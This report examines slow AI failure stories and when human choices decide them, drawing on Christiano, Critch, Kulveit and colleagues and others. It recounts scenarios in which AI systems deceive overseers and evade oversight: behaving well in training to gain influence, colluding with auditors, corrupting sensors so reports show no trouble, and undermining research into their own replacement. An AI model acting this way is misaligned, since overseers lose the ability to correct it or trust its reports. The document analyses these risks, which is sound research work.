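# Early preparation and the timing of human choice in slow AI failure stories

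## What is a slow AI failure story, and what is the claim about early choice?

A slow failure story is an account of an AI catastrophe in which human control erodes over years through ordinary incentives, without one decisive event. Writers on AI risk usually contrast such stories with the older and better-known story of a sudden takeover, in which a very capable AI system seizes power or destroys humanity in a short time. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the sudden kind "decisive" and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In her own "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This story also ends with an event, but the trigger can be modest because the society is already fragile.

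*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that doesn't even need a trigger. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and thought, these systems no longer depend on people, and voting and buying lose much of their force. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content, much as governments that live on oil revenue do today. This can happen without any AI plotting it. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which the paper says could plausibly lead to extinction.

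### From advice to decisions to checking

In an invented example, a grocery wholesaler employs twelve buyers, who decide each day how much lettuce and how many eggs to order. The firm brings in an AI system to forecast demand, and the buyers treat its forecasts as advice. The forecasts are good, and within a couple of years the buyers accept nearly all of them. The manager then lets the system place the orders itself, and the buyers check a sample each week. Later a second AI system takes over the checking, partly because twelve people cannot read forty thousand orders and partly because a rival has laid off its buyers and cut its prices. Every step saves money, and a sensible manager could defend each one to the board, but nobody at the firm ever decides to give up control of purchasing.

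Rivals contribute to this through competitive adoption, in which AI spreads because firms or states that hold back fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put firms at a disadvantage, and perhaps make them uncompetitive.

Suppose that the system's developers trained it to raise profit per order. This is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable target, such as profit or user approval, that developers train an AI system on in place of what people want. The owners want profit, but they also want suppliers who survive a bad harvest and shops that trust them, and the profit on a single order reflects neither. An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its users or overseers want. A system that pursues profit per order while its suppliers go out of business lacks intent alignment, however much it raises that profit.

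After some years, the contracts, the warehouse and the software are all set up for machine ordering. If the directors came to prefer the old arrangement but could not afford to return to it, the firm would be in lock-in. Lock-in means that an arrangement persists because leaving it has become too costly, even if a better one exists.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The wholesaler gave up most of the sensing when it handed over forecasting, and the deciding and acting when it handed over ordering. But its directors still set the goal and can change it. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in levels and that people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. Sienicki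 and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly write that delegation alone does not permanently disempower a society, because people may keep their decision rights, their replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

A slow failure story therefore has to include delegation and explain how it becomes irreversible. A single wholesaler may always be able to reverse it, since it can hire buyers from another firm. If every firm, ministry and court has delegated in the same way, there is no other firm to hire from. Critics most dispute this step from the firm to the society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when one would expect conflict and organised resistance.

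### The upstream view as three claims

Many readers take a lesson about timing from these stories. The upstream view is the claim that people make the choices that decide a slow failure before any crisis, so preparation should come first. Nobody defends it under that name. It is reconstructed from remarks scattered through the literature, which are weaker than the view itself. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, quote a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" leading to a slow erosion of human values. They add that it is currently possible to intervene. Neither remark includes a list of what to do first. A slow failure story can also lead to a different conclusion about timing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the risk management "downstream",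 in handling the integration of AI into society and making sure people's needs are met.

Taken apart, the upstream view consists of three claims:

1. Human power over the outcome is greatest early.
2. The things to do early are to align the objectives of AI systems, to build institutions and laws, and to set standards.
3. Effort should therefore go into those things now.

Aligning objectives means moving from proxy objectives to intent alignment. The institutions people have in mind are often multi-stakeholder ones, which are standing bodies where governments, firms, researchers and the public share in decisions. A standard is an agreed written specification or test for checking a product or an organisation. A small example would be a rule that a purchasing system must log the reason for every order in a form that an outsider can inspect.

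Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, although the "therefore" in the last one makes them look like a single argument. Even if human power does peak early, alignment, institutions and standards could be a poor use of it. The wholesaler's directors are freest to choose before they buy any system, but that is also when they know least about how it will go wrong, so a rule they write then may guard against the wrong thing. The best early task could also be missing from the list. Kulveit and colleagues list four kinds of intervention, the first of which is measuring how much influence people still have. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models mathematically how people lose skills as they come to depend on AI, recommends "fire drills" in which workers practise doing the job without it.

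Even the items on the list may not belong there, because the stories differ about what goes wrong. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) explains that he is describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving it would not be enough, because a society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system in it follows its specification correctly.

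Suppose instead that the list is right. It still does not follow that the next hour or the next million should go there. Some of the work may have to wait for AI systems that do not exist yet, and more money would not bring it forward. Some other problem may have a better claim on the same people. It is also possible that the good time for the work was ten years ago, so that effort now is no longer early effort. (The recommendation can survive the loss of its premise, too. A cheap precaution may be worth taking today even if human power over the outcome does not peak early.)

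### Three meanings of "early"

"Now" may no longer be early, depending on what "early" means. People who call for early action may mean action before a crisis, before wide adoption, or now. These coincide while hardly anyone uses a technology, so treating them as the same does no harm, but they differ once adoption is under way.

This report defines early and late choices relative to adoption. An early choice is one people make before they widely rely on AI systems for the function in question, and a late choice is one they make after that. The upstream view measures timing relative to the crisis instead. Suppose the wholesaler moves to machine ordering in year three, in year six its directors start requiring a person to sign every order above a certain size, and in year ten its customers' shelves go empty. The rule is a late choice because the firm has already relied on the system for three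 years, but it also fits the upstream view because it comes four years before the crisis. If the rule succeeds, one writer can cite it as proof that early action works and another as proof that late action does, even though they agree on the facts. Much of the apparent disagreement about timing may be of this kind.

Whether "now" is early depends on the function. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues noted that algorithms already made some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, while individual people still guided most economic activity. By then, the chance to choose early had largely passed for product recommendation but was mostly still open for drafting laws or commanding police and soldiers.

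Before AI takes over a function, people can set conditions, such as what the system will aim at, who can overrule it and what happens if it fails. Afterwards, they have to change an arrangement that others already depend on, against the interests of whoever profits from it. Advice to act before adoption is then useless to them, though advice to act before the crisis may still be useful. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door. People choose whether to open it and, separately, whether to walk through. Adopting AI involves a long series of decisions by many firms and offices, so there are many choices to make after the invention and before any crisis.

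### The crisis and the point of no return

A crisis is the stage at which harm is plain enough that most people agree something has gone wrong. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer regain control. It can pass without anyone noticing, so it may come before the crisis.

At the wholesaler, the last buyer who could run purchasing by hand retires in year seven, when the firm has its best profits yet. Three years later the shelves are empty and everyone agrees there is a problem, but by then nobody at the firm knows how to order produce, and it has no money to learn. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pattern in a whole economy, where strong growth and apparent prosperity could mask the loss of human influence. Crisis researchers also recognize threats of this general type outside AI. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call them creeping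 crises, threats whose potential for disruption people do not fully understand.

Christiano places the cutoff at about the same point. In his replies to readers, he says the part of his story that matters is the last period in which people could still have done something, and that this period ends before the visible disaster. He also warns that it could look quite brief to an onlooker.

Two recent papers try to make the idea more exact. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) introduces a "reversibility threshold" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). Institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise until this threshold is crossed, after which rebuilding would take so much money for so long that no institution could justify the expense when AI systems already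 do the work. In the model of *The enrichment paradox*, a small improvement in AI can tip a population over a threshold into a sharp loss of skill, which a risk assessment that assumes steady, proportional change would miss. Recovery is then far slower than the loss was, because people in the model with almost no skill left relearn at almost no speed. This result comes from equations and would need testing on real workers. The same paper points out that systems near such thresholds sometimes give signs beforehand, such as larger fluctuations, so people might notice the point of no return before they reach it.

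A point of no return is also less fixed than the phrase suggests. Year seven is the wholesaler's point of no return if the firm has only its own money to spend. If a bank would lend it the cost of training new buyers, the point comes later. The reversibility threshold can shift too, because it concerns what "normal institutional processes" can reverse, and a society in an emergency may go beyond them. A claim that some date is too late always rests on an assumption about which remedies are available, and to whom. Influence can also decline so steadily that no single date is the point of no return.

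A warning shot is a limited, visible AI failure that could prompt a response before a larger one. For example, in year five the wholesaler's system might order ninety tonnes of strawberries for a town whose residents are away on holiday, leading the directors to rehire two buyers. That late choice may save the firm because someone there still knows the job. If the same mistake happened in year eight, the directors would have nobody to learn from. If slow failures usually produce a visible warning while people can still turn back, waiting for one is relatively safe. If the harm stays hidden until after the point of no return, people can prevent it only through choices they make before most of them agree that anything is wrong.

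## Where do the stories themselves place the decisive choices?

The upstream view relies on a handful of texts, mostly short and several of them blog posts. Their plots overlap considerably, but they differ on when people could last have changed course and how much anyone could have done beforehand. A reader who knows only the plots can miss these differences, because the remarks on timing are usually in a closing note or a reply to a comment.

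### A track chosen early

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) contains the best single sentence for the upstream view. Bostrom sorts the disasters that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects into four classes. A "bang" is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. A "whimper" is much slower. A posthuman civilisation, whose members have gone far beyond present human abilities, arises and then changes gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished.

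His remark about near-term choices, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, concerns one such whimper, in which evolution wears away humanity's potential or its core values. He wrote that even a slow decline could matter for policy, because those choices may set humanity on a track that "inevitably leads to this outcome". The point of no return would then come at the start of the decline.

That is almost exactly the upstream view, but it depends on the word "inevitably". Bostrom argues that people learned to deal with accidents, wars and epidemics through trial and error, and have evolved no comparable way to deal with existential risks. The argument is strong for a bang, which leaves nobody to try again. But a slow decline gives people many smaller errors to learn from, unless an early choice has already made the learning useless. Bostrom's sentence doesn't name the choices that would do this,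 and he hedges it with "may" and "could". Writing about nanotechnology weapons, he also points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

### The last period in which people could act

In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, while other goals lag behind. Trial and error works much better for reducing reported crime than for actually preventing crime, so law enforcement ends up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to do something with the money, their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect.

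At first, people keep up by noticing problems, improving the proxies and imposing ad hoc restrictions. Later, repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave those to trial and error too. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at reform, and a state that sharply slows down AI falls behind economically and militarily.

The other half of the post is more violent. Some AI systems come to seek influence, and training does not remove them, because a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well in training. They behave usefully until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off such a failure, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate.

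Christiano's clearest statement about timing is in a reply to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. Shulman had complained that the post misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control, and he pointed to a Vox article that had read it that way. Christiano conceded that he had been unclear about the end state, but said he had focused on the gradual phase because "that's where I think the action is". He wrote that by the time robot armies are killing everyone it is far too late, and that common sense would blame the earlier point at which everything got out of control.

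The remark is compatible with the claim that human power peaks early, but it is not evidence for it. A last chance to act need not be the best one, and the choices described here come late, before the disaster but well after adoption. In the gradual phase, AI already does much of the work of business and policing, and people are fixing its proxies as they go.

A solution to intent alignment would have changed the outcome. Christiano sets no deadline for one, and he says in the same thread that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even where they fail, he expects them to have solved enough of it to prevent the most blatant failures for a good while. Shulman goes further, predicting that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and would largely reverse earlier damage, such as the manipulation that comes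 from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to reverse such damage, he thinks they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. On this account, people can recover from early mistakes as long as they keep that power.

Other readers' responses cast doubt on whether anyone can date the last chance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the post simply described current events, in which case some of the early period was already over in 2019. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He found it too vague to distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. For example, it was unclear whether AI would have to control the military for a failure to be final, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough.

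One passage in the 2019 post does favour preparation. Christiano writes that people may be unable to respond to influence-seeking systems until they get a clear warning shot, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning. He adds that mitigation may be expensive without a good technological solution. People who already had such a solution would depend less on the warning.

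In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano said that many risks of an AI-driven future are in some sense "not our risks to deal with", because they will fall to a later civilisation run largely by AI systems. Other risks belong to the early transition, when AI systems are not yet competent enough to help much, and there "a lot of the work falls to us". He described these transition risks as similar to alignment. His best guess was that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. Anyone who started work only when AI had doubled productivity would have very little time, so the interview supports early preparation better than the post does.

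### Different actors, the same ending

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of one story. In the first, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers soon find that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing begin to trade with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. Critch calls them the Production Web.

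The web supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it harms anyone. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are certain of the answer, they depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then describes variants of the story, and humanity dies out in all of them. In one, software takes over engineering before it takes over management. In another, the banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original story the companies abandoned the banks for digital currencies. The fastest variant starts with trading programs that need no human managers. Five of them exist on day 30, and by day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company.

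The repetition is meant to show that it matters little who takes a given step, because competitive pressure to produce works as a feedback loop that rewards whoever automates next and eliminates whoever doesn't. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and if the leader drops back, someone else leads. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than keeping just one person away from the restaurant.

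For the same reason, Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would be enough. If the grocery wholesaler keeps its buyers on staff, it loses customers to the rival that laid its own off. He would also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He thinks it is arguably necessary to work on both the actors and the pressure, but admits that someone still has to work out what level is tolerable.

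This advice concerns where to intervene and settles little about when. Competitive pressure exists both before the first management assistant goes on sale and after the last manager has left, so people could in principle ease it at either time. In the variant with the automated banks, they wait too long. By the time some of them ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

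That variant is also a problem for the view that laws should come first. Its governments act before the harm is clear, requiring companies to report regularly on what they spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or lose significance. These early laws fail because each covers only one country.

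Critch says he is describing problems before solutions. He thinks the problems are tractable but doesn't expect to convince anyone of that in the post. For now he asks for research, particularly from people who study how multiple AI systems learn and interact. He also endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition between regulatory solutions, meant to let regulation keep pace with technology. Such competition would have little point if people could get the rules right at the start instead of having to keep adapting them.

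A later reviewer of the post objected that nearly all of its scenarios assume an efficient economy. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel against a change they dislike. If the reviewer is right, the pressure is weaker than Critch supposes and people have longer to act.

### Patches that nobody can judge

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is the hardest of these texts to reconcile with the upstream view. ("Outer" alignment concerns whether developers train a system on the right objective.) In the story, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. Investors make a lot of money, and the American defence establishment wants the boom to go as fast at home as in China. Before long nobody can judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so people judge by results. Their account balances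 go up, the products sell, and the cities survive in the war games.

People fix problems as they appear. When a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, developers start to penalise gains that later turn out to be fraudulent. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and from then on developers train on the corrected figures and add a heavy penalty. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the communications to make everything look fine, so the military adds satellites and other indicators. Each patch works, and the AI systems learn to treat early figures as a clue to what people will conclude later, including whether anything will look suspicious next year.

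Law develops in the same way. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to a person or firm, so governments bring in surveillance and bookkeeping that make someone answerable for every attack. The cities are safe, but people don't really understand the rules, and AI systems maintain much of the machinery behind them. Treaties prevent some of the worst offences between states, and people can tell that they work, at least roughly, because nobody is dying.

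This society responds successfully to every warning shot. But every patch improves a measurement, and people can improve a measurement only while they can work out what it misses. They lose that ability as machines build the sensors and check one another. For a time, watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, one kind of AI auditor always reports that nothing is wrong, while a more sceptical kind always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms people understand. In the end the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, and the reports show no trouble even though people are dead or powerless.

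In Christiano's story, people could still stop long after adopting AI. At a stage when many already find the situation frightening, he writes, they still understand enough to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. No country can do this alone without accepting military irrelevance, so the United States and China would have to stop together. They don't, partly because life is getting better and it isn't clear what the harm is. No event marks the end of the opportunity. When the catastrophe arrives, the experts aren't surprised, and they can't point to a sudden event that they could have avoided had they known.

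Christiano writes in his closing notes that he expects a huge amount of alignment work to be under way in such a situation, some of it done by powerful AI assistants, and that a lot would depend on how well people organised it and recognised good ideas. He says he has not chosen a story in which alignment work is "particularly valuable in advance". He thinks that might require a much quicker takeoff (the period in which AI goes from fairly useful to overwhelmingly capable) or a society that handled the situation much worse as it unfolded.

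How far this weakens the case for early alignment work depends on whether either condition is likely to hold, and his other remarks support different answers. He centres the story on a gap of about three years between a "kind of weird" world and one of runaway change, though this feels a bit fast to him and his guess ranges from three years to thirty. He says a much slower takeoff would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people in the future would have time to solve the problems, which favours late work.

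However, Christiano says at the outset that his fictional society handles AI more competently than he expects the real one to. At the end he describes a likely family of stories in which everything is "a complete mess" much earlier, with AI systems committing widespread fraud while the mechanisms for correcting them break down. If the real response is that bad, his own exception applies and early alignment work becomes more valuable. Someone who is pessimistic about governments can therefore accept everything in Christiano's note and still want to work on alignment first.

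The note also covers only alignment. Rivals who want to shut down together need a way to agree on it and to check that the other side has complied, and governments could hardly improvise that in the middle of a boom. A reader could take this as a reason to build institutions early, though Christiano doesn't draw that conclusion.

### Foresight, stopgaps and accumulating harm

Critch later returned to the Production Web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). The paper classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, and uses the story to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. This version adds a passage on timing, in which the web at some point turns from helpful to harmful and the characters find it hard to tell when. The change is so gradual that they struggle to act together, and eventually it becomes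 irreversible.

Even then they can try to stop the web physically. In the best case they succeed, but the shutdown causes decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case there is a war with the companies, or humanity dies out before it can organise a defence. The best case gives a reason to act early even if there is no point of no return, because people may be able to take back control late, but only with hardship they would have done almost anything to avoid.

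Critch and Russell draw the lesson that "effective regulatory foresight and coordination is key". This is the closest any of these texts comes to the institutional part of the upstream view. They compare algorithms with food. The lead in one meal may be imperceptible, but small amounts add up to mental health problems. The United States avoids this through the Food and Drug Administration, which relies on classifying and testing food and drugs and on requiring shops to keep legible records. The comparison is good support for regulating slow harms but weaker support for foresight, since people had to learn what lead does before they could write a rule about it.

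In a companion story, courts and regulators try to ban a free tool that predicts who will be arrested, but only after employers have begun using it. The privacy case against the tool is hard to make because it relies on information that anyone can get or buy, so the tool stays in use.

Kulveit and colleagues offer the longest list of remedies. To measure human influence, they would track indicators such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it. They would limit AI influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue progressively. To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and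 AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They also call for research on "system-wide alignment", or keeping a whole civilisation of people and AI systems in line with human interests.

The limits on AI influence most resemble the early laws of the upstream view, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". A limit usually requires people to give up something of value, and the more they give up, the stronger their incentive to get round it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues still want the limits as a step towards sturdier solutions. The value of the limits depends on the work people do after adopting them, while they still hold.

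Some of that work can't be finished early. AI delegates that can keep up with competition require capable AI. System-wide alignment probably requires fundamental research, because nobody yet has a compelling picture of how highly capable AI and real human influence could coexist. Kulveit and colleagues state that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They say intervention is currently possible, but they don't know where any tipping points lie, so they don't estimate how long it will stay possible.

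They argue for acting early because they think failing systems reinforce one another, and they worry that the process may undermine the usual ways of correcting course. But they also warn that people may not easily recognise the harms in advance, which makes it hard to know what early action to take.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis puts even less emphasis on any one moment. If accumulated harms leave a society open to collapse, people can intervene at each harm and keep restoring resilience until the trigger comes. Early repairs help because neglected harms pile up. But the story doesn't start with a decisive choice, and a society that began well could still fail through twenty years of poor maintenance.

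### What readers add

| Text | Last chance to change course | What would change it | Work in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Possibly at the outset | Near-term choices, unspecified | May decide the outcome |
| Christiano (2019) | The gradual phase, while people can still repair proxies | Solving intent alignment | No deadline given, but a warning shot may never come |
| Critch | Before people depend on the Production Web | Less competitive pressure, together with aligned systems | Research on processes with many actors |
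| Christiano (2021) | While rivals could still shut down together | A joint shutdown, or successful alignment work at the time | Perhaps especially valuable only with a much faster takeoff or a much worse response |
| Critch and Russell | Before the change becomes irreversible, though a ruinous shutdown may remain possible | Regulation and coordination | Regulatory foresight is "key" |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Unknown, but still open in 2025 | Measurement, limits on AI, stronger human influence, system-wide alignment | Limits serve mostly as stopgaps |
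| Kasirzadeh | Before the trigger | Fewer accumulated harms, more resilience | The hypothesis singles out no early choice |

These texts broadly support one part of the upstream view, that people can lose their chance to act before the harm is plain to everyone, so waiting for a crisis is dangerous. But it is readers who infer that the decisive choices must come before adoption. In both of Christiano's stories, people go on making effective choices after AI is in wide use, and for years they choose rather well.

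The claim that human power is greatest early is also mostly an inference. Only Bostrom comes close to stating it, and he hedges. The inference has some support, since a story in which options disappear year by year implies that people had more of them at the start. But the characters in Christiano's 2021 story also gain resources over the years, above all AI systems that can help with alignment.

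Failure stories are also difficult to use as evidence about timing. An author who has decided that the catastrophe will happen must write every late remedy so that it fails or the characters don't try it. Late choices therefore fail in these stories partly because the plot requires it. A collection of failure stories would also exclude any story in which people noticed the trouble in year six and fixed it.

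The list of early tasks has the weakest basis of all. Alignment comes from Christiano, and regulation from Critch and Russell. Standards are barely mentioned, and none of these authors recommends all three together as first steps. They also doubt one another's remedies. Critch thinks that aligning particular systems won't be enough, and so do Kulveit and colleagues, who expect limits on AI to hold only imperfectly. In Christiano's story, regulations and treaties work for years before society fails. A reader can get the list only by taking each item from the author who trusts it most and ignoring the others' doubts.

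## Why would changing course become harder over time?

The upstream view's first claim is that human power over the outcome is greatest early. For that to be true, something must stop people in year ten from doing what they could have done in year two. Readers of Christiano's 2019 post noted that it doesn't fully explain why nobody fixes the systems in time. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, answered with five causes of lock-in: short-term incentives, regulatory capture, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, dependence combined with lost skills, and resistance from the AI systems themselves.

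Kulveit and colleagues describe most of the same pressures in more detail. The pressures in the two accounts can be regrouped into five mechanisms that would operate even if no AI system ever resisted anyone. Each should leave an observable sign, without which nobody could tell whether it was at work or only sounded plausible.

### Dependence and the cost of stopping alone

People depend more on a system as they arrange other things around it. In the grocery wholesaler's first year with forecasting software, the buyers lose an afternoon to a fault. By year six, the whole firm is set up for machine ordering, so the same fault stops deliveries.

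Clarke asks what people would do if research suggested that using electricity would make the future worse. They would probably look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research. Giving up electricity would disrupt society so badly that it could cause wars and other dangers, so even people who accepted the finding might decide against it. A historical example is farming, which arguably made human life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, though scholars dispute some of the evidence from ancient remains. But farming communities had grown too large to go back to hunting and gathering.

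People can also come to depend on a system they never chose. Kulveit and colleagues think people may come to need AI to take part in some areas of cultural life, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

An organization can measure its dependence on a system by switching the system off and timing how long work continues. A hospital could try this with its scheduling software on a quiet Sunday. If the hospital could have managed without the software for a month three years ago but can now manage for only a day, it has become more dependent, even if its managers believe otherwise.

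A firm that could manage without AI may still be unable to afford to give it up, because its rivals keep using it. Human workers cost more partly because of the law. Employers have to meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that few such requirements apply to AI systems. A government could narrow that part of the cost gap through taxes. It could do much less about training, since a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a new purchasing employee takes years to train.

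Clarke finds a fairly close precedent in the colonisation of New Zealand. The British offered guns and metal tools for land. A Māori tribe that traded was stronger than one that refused, and tribes without guns suffered devastation in the Musket Wars. But the sales made room for more settlers, and in 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. No tribe could have prevented this by refusing to trade on its own. (The British had purposes of their own from the start, whereas a slow failure story can do without anyone who intends the result.)

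What happens to firms that hold back shows how strong this pressure is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries, and one could do the same within an industry. If wholesalers with human buyers survive by charging slightly more, as some bakers who shape loaves by hand do, any firm can go back to human buyers on its own. If they all close within a few years, a firm can go back only when its rivals do too.

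### Loss of judgement and skill

People can correct only the faults they can see. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. These figures come from a podcast, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement. Interviewing officers could still reveal the discrepancy, but if software had both recorded the crimes and written the summaries, there might have been nobody to interview.

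The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in a reply to Clarke that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people one for one shouldn't make an institution harder to understand. Another reader answered that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but Facebook's ranking algorithm is harder to question. Shah also expects that people could still prevent the failure while AI systems are replacing individual workers, but that it is probably far too late by the time the systems replace whole institutions.

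Disagreement makes the problem worse, because the evidence favours one side. AI systems that pursue a proxy objective improve the figures people use to judge them. Anyone who thinks things are going well can cite those figures, while anyone who is worried may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Even without a long-range plan, the systems might also interfere with the evidence. In Clarke's example, a police AI that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day offers better protection to people who don't complain. More general systems could do worse, for example by cutting funding for research into their replacements.

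One sign that changing course is becoming harder is a widening gap between the figure a system improves and an independent measure of the same thing. For example, officials can compare reported crime with a survey that asks households whether anyone has robbed them. If the gap between the two grows, officials who rely on reported crime are losing track of how much crime there is, and they can't detect this if the government has cancelled the survey to save money.

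Skills can disappear even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a human skill because they expect machines to take it over. Employers cut training, and students choose another subject. Clarke similarly expects most human medical, business and law schools to close once AI does the work. Anticipatory disinvestment can begin before AI is adopted, so a trade may run out of apprentices while people still do all of its work. The human alternative to AI can therefore weaken while an early choice is still possible.

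Enrolments, training places, the average age of people who can do the job unaided, and regular tests without the software could all be used to detect this loss of skill. The loss matters where people would need the skill to check an AI system or take over from it, as with a doctor reading a scan or an official drafting a tax law. Other skills, such as shoeing a horse, can become rare without much harm.

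### Political influence

Those who profit from a system have the money and the motive to defend it. Clarke reports that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were trying to bring in new rules, and that five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. What the companies gained from this lobbying is harder to measure than what they spent.

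The defenders need not be rich. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc that includes employees of AI companies, service firms and suppliers of infrastructure, whose livelihoods depend on AI's expansion. The wholesaler's lorry drivers might join it if they feared that slower ordering would mean less work for them. Meanwhile, the twelve buyers, who would have argued for the old arrangement, have left the trade.

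One sign of this shift would be a rising share of tax revenue from AI profits and a falling share from wages. Another would be popular proposals repeatedly failing once AI-dependent industries oppose them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much AI systems themselves take part in lobbying and financial regulation.

### When one check weakens another

A society might survive trouble in one area if other areas could correct it. Governments regulate markets, public opinion restrains governments, and consumers can boycott companies. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks may fail together.

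Harmful influence can spread through the same connections. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gains economic power from AI could do the same, and the friendlier laws it won would then bring it more money and influence.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most of the paid work, and the government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. People can still buy food, but the government now pays its citizens instead of living on their taxes, which gives it economic power over them. Similarly, a government that protects people from AI propaganda gains some control over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government would limit that danger, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to AI's influence on voters' opinions.

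Finally, companies, governments and individuals all face incentives to hand work to AI at the same time, so there may be no unaffected part of society left to help the others change course.

The argument from remedies is the most troubling of the three, because it applies even when a policy succeeds. But in the tobacco example, many governments did eventually tax cigarettes, ban advertising and change public attitudes, using the same connections that the industry had used. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which kind of influence would prevail. Government revenue from sources other than workers doesn't always corrupt a state, either. Norway was a settled democracy before it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one.

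### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, published by the economist W. Brian Arthur in 1989, shows mathematically how a chance advantage can decide which technology wins. In the model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn to improve it. Economists call this increasing returns.

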